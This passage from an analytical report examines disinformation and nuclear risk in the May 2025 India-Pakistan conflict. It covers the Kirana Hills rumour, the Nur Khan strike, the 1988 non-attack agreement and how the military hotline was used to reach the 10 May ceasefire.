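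### A false nuclear alarm

A rumour about nuclear weapons could do more harm than one about a port or a cricket stadium. If Pakistan's leaders believed that India was destroying their arsenal, they might move or prepare the remaining weapons to avoid losing them. India could detect those preparations and mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.

One such story was that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. It was somewhat plausible because India had cratered the runways at nearby Sargodha air base. Clary traces the rumour to false posts about radiation leaks and to ambiguous video of a strike in hilly country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said in mid-May that, on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. The agency does not inspect Pakistan's weapons sites, so it could not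 rule out a strike on the hills, but its statement contradicted the claims of a leak that believers in the strike were citing as evidence.

The organised part of this rumour is very unlikely to have affected the fighting, because the near-identical posts about a leak that Khan and colleagues detected appeared on 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. Pakistan's military was also unlikely to be fooled about a site on its own territory, since it could send someone to look, unlike foreign governments and the public in both countries. The rumour would have been harder to dismiss if it had spread during the strikes of 10 May and communications to a base had been cut off.

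Even a commander who believed the false content might not have used nuclear weapons. McClafferty explains that the temptation to "use them or lose them" is strongest when one side's nuclear forces are much weaker than the other's, and SIPRI's warhead estimates for India and Pakistan are close. She judges that both governments saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first in May 2025. But her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how far this was true, and a false report of a strike on the arsenal could change how a government weighs first use.

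### Rebuttals take up attention

False content can cause harm even if no official believes it, because someone has to check and answer it. Officers who are busy with rumours have less time for real warnings and may miss a signal or take longer to recognise an error.

General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff and most senior officer, estimated that the military spent 15% of its time during the operation countering fake news. The estimate is in the headline of the Times of India article that Wan cites, but Wan refers only to "substantial resources".

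Chauhan's 15% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose time it covers or how he arrived at it. Rebutting false claims is part of a press officer's job, but the risk would be much greater if air-defence commanders spent 15% of their time on it during a missile attack. Chauhan also had an interest in stressing the scale of the problem, since his government was in a dispute over the facts, including its own aircraft losses. No one has identified a warning that the military missed, or a decision it delayed, because its staff were dealing with fake news. Pakistan has no comparable public estimate.

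### Dangers from real events

The night of 9–10 May provides clearer evidence of nuclear danger. At about 2:30 am Pakistan time, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad for the blasts to wake people in the capital. The base is in the Chaklala military cantonment, as is the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. According to Clary, the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. He therefore distinguishes between striking near nuclear-related facilities, which India did, and trying to strike them.

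Pakistan's leaders may not have drawn that distinction in the middle of the night. McClafferty considers the strike the most significant risk of inadvertent escalation in the conflict, because Pakistan's leaders could have read it as a sign that India could cut them off from their nuclear forces. Former Indian officers told her that nuclear facilities were not the target, but another former officer said that the site's location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

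There is some evidence that the strike caused alarm. Indian media reported that Indian intelligence had intercepted communications in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command system. Clary mentions the report but says the available data cannot show whether Pakistan understood the signals India meant to send. The report also relies on one side's intelligence service, so it needs some caution.

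At 7:30 am, five hours after the strike, Reuters cited Pakistan's military as saying that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. At about 10:30 am the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that no meeting had been scheduled.

Clary says the announcement would have been the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict. He thinks Pakistan's leaders probably held back from the meeting to allow more time for a ceasefire, which they were discussing with the United States that morning. The announcement may instead have been meant to hasten American involvement. Confusion between the military and the civilian government would also fit the public facts. Whichever explanation is right, the report came from an official source and a reputable news agency, so a reader who ignored every anonymous post would still have seen it.

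American officials were worried before either the Nur Khan strike or the announcement about the National Command Authority. CNN reported that they received "alarming intelligence" on 9 May, and Vice President JD Vance called Modi that evening, Indian time. Clary points out that neither event can therefore have been the original cause of their concern. The content of the intelligence remains unknown, but he raises preparations to launch ballistic missiles and a change in nuclear readiness as possibilities.

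Eleven of McClafferty's interviewees stressed that a technical failure during the 2025 fighting could also have sent the crisis out of control. India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake in 2022, but that was in peacetime and did not lead to a conflict. Pakistan would have had little reason to believe that a missile arriving on 9 May 2025 was an accident.

These dangers would have existed without false content, although it could have made them worse. Korda warned about the combination of strikes and disinformation. One dangerous combination would be a real strike near nuclear facilities followed by an invented report that it had hit them. Both occurred in May 2025, but the coordinated posts about radiation came only after the two armies had stopped fighting.

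### What the 1988 agreement covered

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It took effect in 1991 and covers reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and other sites that hold nuclear material or large amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their coordinates.

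The agreement does not protect air bases, missile units or military headquarters simply because they have a role in nuclear war. The strike on Nur Khan therefore did not break it on the known facts, and an attack on the offices of the Strategic Plans Division might not have either. Whether the agreement covers the Kirana Hills is less clear. Its wording could cover a warhead store, because warheads contain nuclear material, but the lists are secret and outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan has declared any such site.

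The agreement also does not provide for inspections or a way to investigate a reported attack. If a rumour spreads that one country has bombed the other's nuclear store, the accused government can deny it and the other can check its own site, but the agreement does not require either to share what it knows with the other.

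## What the military hotline did in the ceasefire

India and Pakistan settled the terms of the ceasefire on the hotline between their armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), who plan and run operations and brief their army chiefs. In May 2025 the DGMOs were Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai of India and Major General Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan. Published accounts largely agree on when they spoke on 10 May, but the Indian, Pakistani and American governments disagree about what led to the calls.

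### How the hotline works

According to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025), the two countries set up the line after their 1971 war and modelled it on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Unlike that hotline, which served political leaders, the DGMO line connects military officers, who need their governments' permission to agree to anything important. The line is open day and night, and the DGMOs have a standing call at 10 am every Tuesday, according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*. Anil Bhatt, a former Indian DGMO, told the magazine that the system is effective in practice, though "not defined in books".

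Most hotline traffic is routine. *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024), a paper from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, describes a weekly exchange of notes, mostly about activity on the Line of Control. The armies also used the hotline in October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani-held territory. After the Kargil War of 1999, the DGMOs used their contacts to exchange information about prisoners and the dead.

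On larger matters the commanders have followed their governments. In 1999 India's prime minister told his army chief that Pakistan had agreed to withdraw its forces, and Pakistan's DGMO rang his Indian counterpart a day later to arrange the details. In 2018 the DGMOs promised to honour a 2003 ceasefire "in letter and spirit", according to Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree to implement 2003 ceasefire*. The two armies had to repeat the promise in 2021, when they agreed to observe all their ceasefire agreements strictly from midnight on 24–25 February, according to the *Joint Statement* (2021) from India's Ministry of Defence. That truce was already weakening by early 2025, and it collapsed after the Indian strikes of 7 May.

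Accounts differ on how well the line has worked in past crises. Open Magazine, which relies largely on retired Indian officers, describes the Tuesday call as unbroken, even during the Kargil War. McClafferty writes that the hotline has sometimes gone unused because each side feared the other would use it to mislead. Both accounts could be partly right, since officers can talk routinely about border incidents without trusting each other on more important matters.

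### The calls in May 2025

| Indian time | Contact | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, after the strikes | India sends Pakistan a message over the hotline. | India's claim only |
| 9 May, 21:30 | US Vice President JD Vance calls Modi and urges India to talk to Pakistan directly. | |
| 10 May, before 08:30 | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. | Exact time |
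| 09:15 | Abdullah calls Ghai, who does not answer. | Why he did not answer |
| Before 11:30 | Rubio speaks to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. | Whether this came before 09:15 |
| Soon after 12:00 | Pakistan's mission in New Delhi repeats the request for a call. | |
| 13:15 | The DGMOs speak briefly. | What they said |
| 15:35 | The DGMOs agree to stop at 17:00. | Some accounts give 15:30 |
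| 17:25 | President Trump announces the ceasefire. | |
| About 18:00 | India announces it. | |
| 12 May | The DGMOs speak again. | |

Several of the hotline times come from a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave parliament. Clary and McClafferty both draw on that timeline, so their agreement does not independently confirm those times.

The 7 May hotline message is the least certain entry. India claims it told Pakistan that it had aimed only at terrorist sites and would stop if Pakistan did not escalate. McClafferty bases this on four interviews and Indian publications, while Clary describes India's public assurances but no hotline message that day. Even if India sent the message, the two commanders may not have spoken, because junior officers can also pass messages.

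Neither chronology lists any hotline contact on 8 or 9 May, which is hard to reconcile with McClafferty's statement that the armies made "consistent use" of the line throughout the crisis. She attributes this to her interviewees, who may know of calls that are not public. The weekly call was due on Tuesday 6 May, hours before the first strikes, but neither chronology mentions it. On the published evidence, the armies used the hotline at the beginning and end of the conflict, with a gap of about three days in which the false reports about Karachi and the coup spread.

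India officially says the 09:15 call went unanswered because Ghai was in meetings. Clary thinks it more likely that the government was deciding what he should say. Chauhan's later comments support this. Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) reports that, after retiring in 2026, he said India had kept Pakistan waiting because it wanted to achieve its military objectives first. Business Today's *'We had not even executed half of our plans'* (2026) quotes the same recollections in its title. Chauhan had an interest in presenting India as the side in control, but his account fits the unanswered call better than the official explanation does.

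India's foreign ministry said the 15:35 call settled the date, time and wording of the agreement. Under it, both armies would stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea. The ceasefire had been in force for 25 minutes when Trump announced it, and for an hour when India did.

Within hours of the ceasefire, people near the border reported explosions. India sent a hotline message threatening a "fierce and punitive" response to any further violations, and Open Magazine reports that the violations then stopped. This is an Indian account, and the timing alone does not prove that the warning stopped them. In a call on 12 May, the DGMOs agreed to consider reducing troops along the border. Asia News Network's *Pakistan-India militaries discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025), reported from Islamabad, describes the call as the first in a series. By then, India had denied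 agreeing to any broader negotiations.

### Who brought about the ceasefire

India describes the ceasefire as a bilateral agreement that Pakistan requested. Trump said it followed "a long night of talks mediated by the United States", and Pakistan publicly thanked Washington. These accounts are partly compatible, because ending the fighting involved three separate tasks: deciding to stop, conveying the offer and agreeing on the terms.

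The two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) settled the terms directly over their hotline, which supports India's description of the ceasefire. Pakistan's DGMO also made the first recorded call on 10 May, so India has grounds for saying that Pakistan made the request.

The United States helped relay the offer. Clary infers that Rubio obtained Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire either from Munir or shortly afterwards from its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar. The State Department published its summary of Rubio's call with Munir at about 08:30 Indian time, 45 minutes before Abdullah first rang Ghai. Shishir Gupta, the journalist close to the Modi government, reported that Rubio then told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop. Jaishankar reportedly replied that any proposal must come through the military hotline. If so, insisting on the hotline let India accept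 an offer it had already heard from Washington and still describe the ceasefire as bilateral.

Other channels seem to have contributed less. Shortly before the conflict, Pakistan appointed its intelligence chief as national security adviser, which gave India's adviser, Ajit Doval, a direct counterpart. Pakistani civilian officials said the two advisers were in contact, but Pakistan's military denied any direct talks. Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain also urged restraint. Gupta reported that after the call with Rubio, India ignored calls from Dar and from Pakistan's traditional allies.

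The two governments made the decision to stop, and their reasons are harder to establish. Rubio had offered Pakistan American help in starting talks with India. Clary considers this an inducement, because India has insisted since 1972 on settling its disputes with Pakistan without outsiders. He thinks Indian military pressure and international persuasion together led Pakistan to stop. Chauhan points instead to Pakistan's belief that its own strikes had worked, an explanation Clary also considers possible. India wanted to deliver the last strike in any escalation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026). India could believe it had done so after its attacks on Pakistani air bases.

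Clary concludes that the United States played a major role, especially in the final hours, and that no other outside government was as effective. He also compares the United States to "an imperfect telephone". Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal, which would have been defensible because India had said publicly that it would stop if Pakistan did. Each government could then sincerely believe the other had asked first. Rubio also announced that the two countries would hold talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", which India quickly denied. India has also rejected Trump's claim that he used trade to secure the agreement.

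The dispute over credit continued in August 2026, when Chauhan hinted that Pakistan had leaked the ceasefire details to Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026). A leak could explain how Trump announced the ceasefire before India did, but the Americans did not need one to know that a ceasefire was close, because Rubio had spoken to both governments that morning.

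### What a hotline can do about false reports

A hotline lets a commander ask the other side about a reported attack without relying on television or social media. Because the conversation is private, an officer may also be able to admit a mistake that his government would not announce.

Neither McClafferty nor Clary records either army using the hotline to correct a specific fake in May 2025. In the nearest case, the unconfirmed conversation about Karachi port at 10:38 on 10 May, Pakistan was reportedly asking about an attack it feared, not about the earlier false broadcasts.

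An army can use the hotline to deny an accusation, but the other army may not believe it. After gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in 2016, the DGMOs spoke at India's request. Pakistan's DGMO rejected the Indian home minister's accusations and asked for usable intelligence, according to Aaj English TV's *Pakistan and Indian army DGMO's establish hotline contact*. India nevertheless sent troops across the Line of Control later that month.

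False official statements make this problem worse. If Abdullah had repeated to Ghai his military's public denial of the drone attacks, Ghai would have had reason to doubt his later statements, even true ones. To admit the attacks, Abdullah would have needed his superiors' permission to contradict their spokesman.

Political leaders also decide whether a call gets through. Thirteen of McClafferty's interviewees said that the hotline's effectiveness depends on whether those leaders are ready to de-escalate. When Abdullah rang at 09:15, India may have guessed that he wanted a ceasefire, and may have had reasons to delay. But he could equally have been calling about a missile launched by mistake, and Ghai could not have known which without answering. A junior officer might have taken an urgent message, but there is no public account of what the two headquarters had arranged for that.

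In a lecture on 25 August 2026, Chauhan may have revealed a case where such a call was needed. Sushant Singh writes in *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (The Caravan) that Chauhan blamed a weapon's unpredictable performance for a strike at the Kirana Hills, which the Indian Air Force had denied hitting. Singh is a strong critic of the government's account and does not quote Chauhan on this point, so it is unclear exactly what Chauhan admitted.

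If a stray Indian weapon did hit the hills, the rumour about them was partly true, and India could have used the hotline to say at once that it had not aimed at a nuclear site. Neither chronology contains such a message. Pakistan might not have believed it, because India would have had reason to say the same thing if it had hit the hills on purpose.

### Proposals and later incidents

Proposals for better crisis communication have mostly been general. McClafferty wants stronger bilateral arrangements so that the two countries depend less on the United States, but does not propose one for disinformation. IST promotes CATALINK, an international system meant to keep adversaries in secure contact during a crisis. This would help if an attack damaged the existing line, but not if one side chose not to answer. Chaudhry (2026), in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?*, also calls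 for ways to defuse tension during crises.

The armies could also use their existing hotline to deal with false reports. The 2018 agreement already provided for settling incidents by hotline and at meetings of local commanders. The two governments could extend the agreement to cover reports of attacks and name duty officers who must always answer. They could also agree in advance on a few facts that each would confirm or deny, such as whether it had fired at a particular place, though each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's answers.

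Two incidents in late 2026 produced similar rival official claims. In September India protested that a Pakistani warship had approached an Indian one at high speed and collided with it in the northern Arabian Sea. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that India accused Pakistan of breaking a 1991 agreement, which includes a three-nautical-mile rule for ships and requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises. CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reports that on 3 October each government summoned the other's top diplomat over a border incident the day before. Pakistan said Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians, while India said the people involved had crossed illegally into its territory. Both incidents were far smaller than the clashes of May 2025, and the governments responded with diplomatic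 protests. It is unclear whether the DGMOs also discussed them, because the armies do not routinely publish records of their calls.
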